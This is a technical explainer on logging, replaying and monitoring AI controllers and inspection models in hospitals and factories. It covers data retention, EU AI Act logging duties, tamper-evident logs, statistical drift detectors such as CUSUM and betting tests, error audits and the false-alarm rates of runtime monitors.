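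Even the signals that a historian stores may be incomplete. To save space, many historians store a new value only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, called the deadband. Suppose the deadband for the dew point is 0.5 °C and the readings, one minute apart, are 10.9, 11.2, 11.3, 11.2, 11.1, 11.2 and 10.9 °C. Five readings in a row exceed 11 °C, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. But no reading differs from the first by more than 0.4 °C, so the historian stores only 10.9 °C, and an investigator would conclude that the alarm was false.

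Slow sampling can make a sensor fault look like a model error. Suppose a loose connector makes the outdoor humidity read 30% from 14:19:50 to 14:20:10. The controller reads its inputs at 14:20:00 and chooses warm water, which would be right for dry air. If the historian samples 30 seconds past each minute, it records 78% at 14:19:30 and 14:20:30, and the model appears to have made a bad choice from good data. Engineers can avoid this by storing the model's exact input values, uncompressed, in the decision record. They can also switch off the deadband for any signal that a monitor depends on.

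Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a chiller trips at 14:19:58 and the controller responds at 14:20:00 by raising the setpoint, because less cooling is available. If the controller's clock is three seconds slow, its command is logged at 14:19:57, and the setpoint change appears to have tripped the chiller. If two clocks may each be wrong by up to two seconds in either direction, the order of two events logged on different clocks is certain only if their recorded times are more than four seconds apart.

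Synchronising every device to one reference clock reduces this error, and logging each clock's measured offset lets an investigator see how much remains. Recording the order of events without relying on clocks also helps. If the PLC copies the decision number into its own log when it applies a setpoint, an investigator knows that the command came before the action, regardless of the two timestamps.

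### How much to keep

The hospital can keep everything, because a year of data fits on one ordinary disk. A decision record of 2 kilobytes, written 288 times a day, takes up about 210 megabytes a year. Recording 500 plant signals every second at 16 bytes each adds about 250 gigabytes.

Cameras are different. Suppose four cameras guide a factory's robots, each taking 30 images a second with 2 million pixels at one byte per pixel. Together they produce

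4 × 2,000,000 × 30 = 240 megabytes a second,

which is 20.7 terabytes a day, or about 3,800 terabytes in six months. Compressing the images to a twentieth of their size would leave 190 terabytes, but this kind of compression alters pixel values, so the model might give a different output when an engineer runs the stored images through it again.

A factory can store far less data by saving images only around triggers, such as a monitor's flag, a worker's override or a protective stop. The cause usually comes before the trigger, so the system needs a rolling buffer, which holds the most recent images in memory and overwrites the oldest. Saving 30 seconds from the buffer and the 10 seconds after the trigger takes 9.6 gigabytes per event.

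| Method | Images stored per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 20.7 TB | Cost |
| Triggered, 20 events a day | 192 GB | No images of errors that nothing flagged |
| Random, one moment in 10,000 | 2 GB | About a 3% chance of catching any part of a given ten-second failure |

The buffer has to be longer than the time between the cause and the trigger. In the hospital, the dew-point flag comes 15 minutes after the bad setpoint, so a 10-minute buffer would record the rise in dew point but not the decision that caused it.

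Trigger-only logs also have a bias that storing more data per event can't fix. Suppose a factory's inspection model judges 100,000 castings, a monitor flags 1,000 of its answers, and experts find that 200 of those are wrong. The engineers know that one flag in five was justified, but they can't tell whether the monitor caught nearly all of the model's errors or very few, because the log contains no unflagged answers.

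Experts can estimate how many errors the monitor missed by checking a random sample of the other 99,000 castings. If they check 2,000 and find six errors, the estimated error rate among unflagged castings is 0.3%, or about 297 errors in total. The monitor then caught 200 of roughly 497 errors, or 40%. Because six is a small count, the 95% range for the share caught is wide, from about 24% to 65%, but it still rules out a monitor that catches 90% of errors.

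The factory can sample some castings at a higher rate than others. It might save 10% of castings with low-confidence predictions and 1% of the rest. In an estimate of total errors, each error found in the first group then counts as 10 and each one in the second as 100, so the log has to include each casting's chance of selection.

A reasonable compromise for the robot cameras is to log the model's outputs and confidence for every image, which takes about a gigabyte a day, and to save images only when a trigger fires, plus a random sample. This uses less than 1% of the storage needed for continuous recording.

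### Replay and explanation

Replay means running the logged inputs through the same software and comparing the result with the logged output. If the hospital's replay returns the logged setpoint of 11.0 °C, the record probably holds everything that determined it. A different result, such as 9.5 °C, means something is missing. The model may keep a memory of earlier readings that nobody saved, or the replay may be using a newer configuration. Different hardware can also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits and occasionally reverses a close decision. Replay also requires the old software, so the hospital or its supplier has to archive every version that has controlled the plant.

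A successful replay shows that these inputs and this software give 11.0 °C, but not why. To learn more, the engineers can change one input and rerun the model. If the setpoint stays at 11.0 °C when they lower the humidity from 78% to 50%, the model is hardly using humidity in such weather, which is a serious finding. The altered inputs should still be physically plausible, because the model's response to a combination that never occurs would mean little. Changing the humidity alone might create such a combination, since humid air also raises the cooling load.

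Other kinds of explanation are weaker evidence. For image models, engineers often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter most. A simple version calculates

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

the amount by which the model's score f changes for a tiny change in pixel xᵢ. Suppose an inspection model's crack score rises with the length of the crack but levels off at 0.99 beyond 5 mm. On a casting with a 20 mm crack, small changes to the crack's pixels leave the score at 0.99, so the map may be dark exactly where the crack is. The crack still caused the verdict, as the engineers could confirm by painting it out and running the model again.

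A language model's stated reasons need the same caution. If a hospital's model recommends a setpoint of 11 °C "because the theatres are empty this afternoon", that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the number. The engineers can test it by replaying the request with a full theatre schedule, several times if the model's output varies between runs. If the model keeps recommending 11 °C, the empty theatres weren't the reason.

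The log should still include both kinds of explanation when the system shows them to people. An operator may have left the setpoint alone because of an explanation, and an investigator would then need to read it. The log should label each explanation as an output of a particular model version, not as the cause of the system's decision.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The supplier of the learned controller would be the provider, and the hospital would be the deployer.

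The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, so a record like the hospital's goes well beyond what the article specifies.

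Standards may eventually specify in more detail what to log. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes a draft international standard with a common information model for logged events. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that this standard had reached the final draft stage and that a European counterpart was at an earlier stage.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep automatically generated logs that are under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to keep those under its own control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short for an investigation. If a customer returns a cracked casting after nine months, a factory that deletes its logs after six months will have lost the inspection record.

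These duties apply if the AI is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act, which has two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI with a use listed in Annex III, such as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is AI that is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product.

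| System | Where its logging duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in heating or electricity supply | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift that needs outside assessment | AI Act, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of factory machinery | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driving system of a car | Vehicle approval law | Set by that law |

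The dates come from a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to its text on EUR-Lex, standards and national authorities weren't ready for the original general date of 2 August 2026. Under a grace period that the amendment also clarifies, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A building owner who buys an older design in 2029 may therefore get a high-risk system without the logging that the Act requires of new ones.

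Vehicles are largely outside the Act because the EU's vehicle approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by those laws, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 are not among them. Vehicle law has its own requirements for data recorders.

Machinery has now moved to Section B as well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and that the European Commission must add AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists Article 19 and a group of articles that includes Article 12 among the provisions to carry over. It doesn't list Article 26, so the new machinery rules may not require a factory to keep its own copies of the logs for at least six months.

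The hospital's controller is a borderline case. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI that solely optimises performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, as damp operating theatres could. The controller would still have to fit one of the two routes, and it may well fit neither, because Annex III mentions heating but not cooling. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, and the hospital would need legal advice on them. The engineering reasons for keeping the log are the same either way.

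### Protecting the log and getting access to it

After an accident, the supplier, the hospital and the operator may each have a reason to want a different record. A hash chain makes changes detectable. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone changes the setpoint in entry 173 from 11 to 9 °C, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person with full control of the computer could recalculate the whole chain, so the hospital should send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The outside party learns nothing about the plant but can prove that the earlier entries haven't changed. Entries are numbered consecutively, so a deletion in the middle leaves a gap. None of this helps if a faulty sensor supplied a wrong value. For machinery, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes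 a draft standard on protection against corruption that also covers tracing logs.

Detailed logs also record people. An override entry shows what a particular operator did at 14:38, a robot's camera films the workers nearby, and room sensors can reveal when someone is in their office. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and data protection law can shorten the retention period. The hospital can log a role code instead of a name and keep the key separately. Blurring faces in camera images may change the model's output on replay, so a factory could keep the original images under restricted access for a few weeks and only blurred copies after that. Operators may also stop giving honest reasons for overrides if they expect managers to use the log against them.

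If the controller runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may control the logs and the hospital may not have a copy. In that case, Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to keep them, and the provider's duty to keep them doesn't entitle the hospital to a copy. The Act does require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

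The purchase contract is therefore the best place to secure access. It should give the hospital a continuous export of the full decision record in a documented format, notice of every version change, and access that continues after the contract ends. If the supplier won't hand over its model, it can agree to archive old versions and run replays on request within a fixed number of days. The hospital can also log what passes between its own equipment and the supplier's without anyone's permission, because its PLC receives every setpoint and its own sensors supply most of the inputs. That log would lack the preprocessing, the rejected alternatives and the model's hash, but it would show whether the supplier's account matches what the plant received.

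Many organisations have never tried to use their logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records. The hospital could test its logs twice a year by picking a random decision from five months earlier and asking an engineer who wasn't on duty that day to reconstruct and replay it.

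## Detecting slow drift and rare failures

The record of decision 173 can explain one bad setpoint, but some problems don't show up in any single record. Dirt builds up on the hospital's cooling coils over months, and each day's setpoints look much like the previous day's. Other failures are so rare that a plant may run for years without one. In both cases, engineers have to combine many records and judge whether a difference is more than chance.

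### Changes that the inputs don't show

Data drift is a change in p(x), how often each model input x occurs, and concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each correct answer y for a given input. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) call these virtual and real drift in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They note that software can detect virtual drift without any correct answers, but detecting real drift typically requires them.

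*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory that uses a model to predict whether a part will fail a later inspection. A change of supplier then makes the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose the model works from a photograph of each casting, the inspection is a pressure test a week afterwards, and 2% of castings fail, as the model predicts. The factory then switches to a more brittle alloy that looks identical, and the failure rate rises to 3.9%. Because the photographs haven't changed, the model gives the same estimates, and no check on its inputs, activations or outputs can reveal the problem. The first sign comes from the pressure tests a week later. Without those tests, it might come from customer returns after several months.

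Process plants have the same problem with soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity such as concentration between occasional measurements. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists sensor drift, new feedstock, maintenance and changes in control policy as reasons a validated soft sensor can slowly become wrong. Its inaccurate estimates can then affect control, alarms and production schedules.

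Drift also varies in speed. If the factory switches alloys overnight, the change is abrupt. If it uses up its old stock first, both alloys are in production for a while and the change is gradual. Dirt building up on a coil causes incremental drift, which has no clear before and after.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Suppose the hospital's engineers take a daily dew point reading after the cooling coil and subtract the value a physical model predicts for a clean coil. While the coil is clean, the difference averages 0 °C with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3 °C.

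A control chart plots each reading against limits, which engineers usually set at μ ± 3σ, where μ is the normal average. Here the limits are ±0.9 °C. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, so a false alarm occurs every 1/0.0027 ≈ 370 readings on average. If dirt raises the average difference by one standard deviation, to 0.3 °C, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new average. Only 2.3% of readings exceed it, so the chart takes about 44 days to raise an alarm.

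The chart is slow because it judges each reading alone. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations instead. Engineers express each reading as a number of standard deviations, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, and keep one sum for increases and one for decreases:

- C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)
- C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds h. The constant k is usually half the shift engineers want to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. In normal operation, subtracting k pulls both sums back towards zero. After an increase of one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 to C⁺ on average, so C⁺ reaches h = 5 after about ten readings.

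*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in the average | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a 1σ shift about four times as fast as the ordinary chart and gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is faster for shifts above about 2.5σ, according to JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, so engineers often run both. The head start sets both sums to h/2 instead of zero, which is useful just after a repair because the engineers will find out sooner if, for example, the hospital cleans its coils and the cleaning doesn't work.

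A CUSUM also gives a rough idea of when a change began, because C⁺ stays above zero from then on. In the textbook's simulation of 15 readings, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading crosses the three-sigma limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. However, C⁺ had been above zero since the second reading, so an engineer who assumed the change began there would have searched the maintenance records for the wrong period.

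Software for detecting drift often includes the Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues show is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM. They also point out that quality engineers fix μ in advance, as a target or from an initial set of data, whereas drift-detection software usually calculates it as the average of all the readings so far, including the latest. Calculating μ this way makes setup easier but is risky when drift is slow. As the coil gets dirtier, μ rises along with the readings, and the software gradually comes to treat a dirty coil as normal.

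#### Charting the model's calibration

Franck and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to check whether a model's probabilities are still calibrated. The method needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a factory can use it on a supplier's model without access to the model's internals. For each outcome, it takes the probability that outcome would have if the model were miscalibrated in a specified way, divides it by the probability according to the model, and adds the logarithm of the result to the sum.

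For the castings, the engineers might specify a doubling of the odds of failure, which raises an estimate of 2% to 3.9%. Each casting that fails then adds ln(3.92/2) = 0.67 to the sum, and each one that passes adds ln(96.08/98) = −0.02. The sum can't go below zero. With the old alloy, the many small subtractions outweigh the rare additions, so the sum stays low. With the new alloy, it rises by about 0.74 per 100 castings.

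#### The cost of many charts

Charting every signal in a plant can produce many false alarms. 200 independent three-sigma charts produce an average of 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms per sample, or about 155 a day with a sample every five minutes.

Widening the limits to 4.35σ would return the combined false-alarm rate of all 200 charts to one in 370 samples, but each chart would then take about 2,500 samples to detect a one-sigma shift, instead of 44. A better solution is to use fewer charts, chosen from the assumptions listed in the safety case.

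### Comparing two windows of data

Control charts like these detect changes in the average. A two-sample test can also detect other changes, such as a wider spread, by comparing a window of recent readings with a window of older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test calculates, for every value, the share of each window below it. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of last July's dew points were below 10 °C and only 15% of this July's are, D is at least 0.25.

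For two windows of n independent readings each, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags a difference when D exceeds about 1.92/√n. With 100 readings the threshold is 0.19, and with 100,000 it is 0.006. A test on a very large window will therefore flag differences far too small to affect the model, so engineers should also decide how large a difference matters.

The KSWIN detector applies this test continuously. It compares the newest readings in a sliding window with an equal number drawn at random from the older part of the window (Wang, 2025, *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*). Because the older part also moves forward, slowly drifting readings can enter it before the difference becomes large enough to detect.

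Another common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts readings into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ/bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of old and new readings in bin i. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2 whatever the sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this on census data with 14 inputs. He drew a batch from the same data every day for 30 days, so there was no drift to find. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average. Chance explains much of this. With ten bins, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

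The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days. Singh's tables show identical results with and without a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. They therefore don't support his conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a detector works, because a test that compared all the inputs at once, with its default settings, hardly ever detected a shift of up to 20 years in people's ages.

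### Tests that allow continuous checking

An engineer who runs an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Some sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks.

One kind of test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets that the casting model's 2% estimate of the failure rate is too low. Each failed casting multiplies the gambler's money by 1.98, and each one that passes multiplies it by 0.98. If 2% is correct, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then shows that the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore check after every casting and raise an alarm at 20 euros, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

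The two multipliers are the ratios from the calibration CUSUM, so the logarithm of the gambler's money is the same sum without the floor at zero. This means a long good period makes the test slower to detect a later change. If the failure rate rises to 3.9% at the start, the money reaches 20 euros after about 400 castings. After 1,000 good castings, the gambler typically has less than a cent left, and detecting the same change takes about 1,200 castings. A CUSUM avoids this delay, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

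*What Changed* (2026) reports that a betting test raised no false alarms in its experiments but took 20% longer to detect drift. It recommends a version that restarts the bet, so that old data doesn't slow detection.

### How the detectors compare

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including readings from gas sensors and accelerometers. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already had, then added a change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change, and tuned each detector on the other six datasets. The score combined the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the detector caught before a deadline. The table gives average ranks for abrupt changes, from 1 (best) to 14.

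| Detector | Inputs swapped, like crossed cables | One class relabelled | High readings of one input removed | One class made rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| CUSUM | 11.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Page–Hinkley | 12.9 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare a model's recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. ABCD(X), which doesn't use correct answers, was the best at detecting swapped inputs and among the worst when a class was relabelled, as expected from the definition of concept drift. It also did badly in the last two columns, where both changes affect the inputs, so a detector that monitors only the inputs can evidently miss data drift as well.

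CUSUM and Page–Hinkley are equivalent methods, so the gap between them is odd. It presumably comes from the baseline and settings the software uses, so the ranks partly reflect how the methods were implemented. Most detectors also did worse on gradual changes.

A detector's results also depend on the model it monitors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) reports that a detector called DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one simple classifier and 1,408 with another on the same data. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on the plant's own model instead of relying on a published figure.

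*What Changed* tuned detectors to give no false alarms on stable data before comparing them. At that setting, Page–Hinkley missed every change in one set of synthetic data. The error-based detectors that could reach this setting still raised alarms when only the inputs had drifted, which could lead a team to retrain the model for the wrong reason. An operator might want such an alarm anyway, since the model may be making more errors, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

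Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their test gave detectors each correct answer immediately, and that shuffling the data removed any patterns over time. In a plant, the correct answers usually come after a delay, and the data contains many such patterns.

### Seasons, shifts and correlated readings

If the hospital compares July with a baseline from April, almost every input will seem to have drifted. The cooling load also falls each weekend, when most of the operating theatres are empty. Engineers can avoid these false alarms by comparing similar periods, such as weekday afternoons with similar weather. They can also chart the difference between a reading and its expected value for the weather and time of day. However, one year of data may be too little to model the expected values, because it covers only one summer.

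Factories have the same difficulty when they change products. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied data from a simulator of a steel rolling mill. Rolling a new type of steel shifts many sensor readings at once, much as a failing bearing might. A model that is updated automatically after each shift may adapt to the failing bearing and stop flagging it. Their method therefore shows a person how much each sensor influences the model before and after the change. In their example, the influence of one electrical current changed direction when the bearing began to fail. This one example doesn't show how often people would decide correctly. Checking the production schedule first would settle many cases more simply.

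Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring readings to resemble each other, causes false alarms that are harder to recognise. Suppose the hospital takes 288 temperature readings a day and the correlation between each reading and the next is 0.9, fading steadily over longer gaps. For estimating an average, n such readings are worth only about

n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)

independent ones, which is 15 for a full day. The daily average therefore varies more than four times as much as it would if the readings were independent. If an engineer sets three-sigma limits for the daily average by assuming independence, the chart will give a false alarm about every other day instead of once a year.

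The engineers can calculate the limits from the actual variation between past daily averages. Alternatively, they can predict each reading from the one before and chart the prediction errors, which are much closer to independent. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a similar remedy for tests that compare windows of data. Its software measures how much past windows of industrial data differed from one another and uses the distribution of those differences instead of a fixed threshold. If the past windows already include drift, the software will treat that much drift as normal, so the hospital should also keep one fixed reference, such as the weeks after a coil cleaning.

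### Obtaining the ground truth

Concept drift may be visible only in the correct answers, so a team needs a regular supply of them. Some arrive on their own, but late, and the delay can distort a chart. In September, customers have had eight months to return castings made in January but only two months to return those made in July. A chart of total returns by month of manufacture will therefore seem to show that quality is improving. Counting only the returns within 60 days of delivery makes the months comparable.

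Other answers come from a second measurement: the factory could X-ray a few castings a day, and a hospital technician could take a calibrated humidity meter into a theatre once a week. A calculation can sometimes replace the second instrument. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work by Chahine and Noura on virtual temperature sensors, which can detect a biased sensor inside a control loop. The paper adds that a team should still ask whether the fault matters for its own controller.

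For most decisions, the team has to choose which cases to check. A random audit gives every case the same chance, so its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one. But it spends most of its effort on easy cases. The team can check doubtful cases more often and correct for this with the same weighting as for castings sampled for the log:

estimated errors = Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the checked cases, eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that case i had of being checked. On average each error then counts as one, provided that every case has some chance of selection.

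Suppose a factory's inspection model has low confidence in its results for 5,000 of 100,000 castings, and 10% of those results are wrong. It has high confidence in the other 95,000, of which 0.1% are wrong. That makes 595 errors in total, and the factory can check only 2,000 castings. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated number of errors and 595.

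| Doubtful cases checked | Confident cases checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (plain random audit, on average) | 1,900 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 104 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 301 |

Favouring doubtful cases helps up to a point. With only 100 confident cases, the audit usually finds no errors among them and estimates a total of about 500. About one time in ten it finds one, which adds 950 to the estimate. A team that mostly wants to find errors to fix may still prefer the last plan, but shouldn't use it to track the error rate.

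Software can reduce the amount of checking by supplying provisional answers. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-generated labels with a few true ones. The method calculates a lower bound on the error level that stays valid even when it is checked continuously.

Inspectors make mistakes too. They may agree with the model's answer if they can see it, so the factory should hide it from them. In an audited system, a sudden improvement in performance deserves attention as well as a decline, because it may mean that a new inspector is missing cracks. Iovine and colleagues, by contrast, argue that only worsening performance should trigger an alarm.

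### When nothing has failed yet

An audit can't measure the rate of something that has never happened, but it can limit how high the rate might be. If a failure has probability p on each of n independent exposures, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in n exposures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a machine fails less than once per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years for one machine or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

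A machine that averages one failure per million hours has only a 5% chance of meeting the requirement to run for three million hours without a failure. To have even a 50% chance, a machine must average no more than about 0.23 failures per million hours.

The hours also have to be independent and representative. A thousand machines that run the same model share its weaknesses, so 125 mild days without a failure across the fleet are little evidence of how the machines will perform on hot days. If the hospital's controller fails mainly in humid weather, the engineers should count humid days. After 30 humid days without a failure, they can say only that the chance of failure on such a day is probably below 10%, even if the controller has run without trouble for thousands of hours in dry weather. An update to the model may make the earlier hours irrelevant.

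### Near misses

Accidents are so rare that a plant can't wait for them to show that safety is getting worse, but near misses are more frequent. If the hospital normally has two dew-point flags in 100 days and the number rises to eight, the engineers can investigate long before a theatre exceeds its humidity limit. They can also trace and fix the cause of each near miss, whether or not the count proves that safety is getting worse.

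Counting near misses improves an estimate of the accident rate only if the factory knows q, the share of near misses that become accidents, from elsewhere, such as records pooled from many similar plants. The accident rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by q. Suppose a factory records 300 near misses between robots and workers in three years and no accidents. By the 3/n rule, q is below 1%. At 100 near misses a year, the bound on accidents is one a year, the same bound the rule gives for three accident-free years without counting near misses.

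Even a good estimate of q can become wrong. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, so 100 near misses a year mean 0.1 expected injuries. An update halves the near misses to 50 a year, but the remaining ones happen at higher speed and one in 200 leads to an injury. Expected injuries rise to 0.25 a year even though the indicator has improved. Recording the speed and distance in each near miss, rather than only counting them, would reveal this.

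Near-miss counts also depend on workers' willingness to report. If workers stop reporting because reports lead to blame, the count falls even though the danger is unchanged. The factory can check for this by comparing the reports with the robots' logs of protective stops. As with safety performance indicators, an accident without any warning in the near-miss counts means that the factory has been counting the wrong events.

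## Setting alarms, testing them and responding

When a model's errors are rare, most of its monitor's flags will be false, even if the monitor is good. This affects how a plant should turn flags into alarms and respond to them.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is wrong, and that a monitor catches 90% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 1% of the right ones. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 are wrong and the monitor flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 right ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, which is about 8%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of errors caught and f the false-alarm rate,

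share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The number of false flags depends on how often the model runs. The hospital's controller makes 288 decisions a day, so it would get about three false flags a day and a real one every four days. A factory camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million frames and about 26,000 false flags a day, or about one every three seconds.

Catching more errors hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only 9% of its flags would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more:

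| False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | Hospital: false flags in 100 days | Camera: false flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 288 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 29 | 2,600 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 3 | 260 |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of errors in every row. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more of them.

Improving the model makes the monitor look worse. When the model is wrong on 1% of its outputs, about 48% of the monitor's flags are real errors. If an update cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the same monitor's share falls to 8%, and operators who weren't told why may decide that the monitor has broken.

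Whether 8% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false flag. In the hospital, it might mean an hour of colder water than necessary, which would cost little, but a robot that stopped every three seconds would be useless. In the runway experiment described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, false alarms offset much of the safety gain.

The false-alarm rate can also be much higher in operation than in testing. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates failure monitors for robots, set the threshold of a monitor like *SAFE*'s to give 5% false alarms on validation data. On the test runs, one version had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

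### Turning flags into alarms

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flags in a row. The camera's frames are taken a thirtieth of a second apart and are nearly the same picture, so a reflection on a wet floor that causes one false flag will probably cause another. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about 2.6 times a day. Suppose instead that after one false flag, the chance of another on the next frame is 90%. The day's 26,000 false flags then come in about 2,600 runs, averaging ten frames each. Since 81% of the runs last at least three frames, the plant still gets about 2,100 false alarms a day. To get down to 2.6, the rule would have to require 67 flags in a row, which takes 2.2 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 45 m in that time.

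A different kind of measurement is better evidence than more frames of the same scene. Suppose the robot also has a laser scanner whose monitor is just as good as the camera's, and the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If an alarm requires both monitors to flag an error, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% and 89% of alarms are real. However, the pair catches only 81% of errors, because an error that either monitor misses raises no alarm.

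Rates per check can also mislead on long tasks, as they do in repeated tests for drift. Like the betting test for drift, the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence and limits the chance of any false alarm in a whole run to a chosen value α. It watches a barrier certificate, a function that is meant to show that the robot can't leave a safe region, and raises an alarm when the evidence against that function is strong enough. A setting a, if larger than 1, makes early false alarms rarer still. By step t of a run of at most K steps, their probability is at most

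α / a^(K − t).

With α = 5%, a = 1.02 and 100 steps, the limit is 1.9% halfway through and 5% at the end. Increasing a reduces unnecessary early stops, but the monitor takes longer to react to a real problem early in the run.

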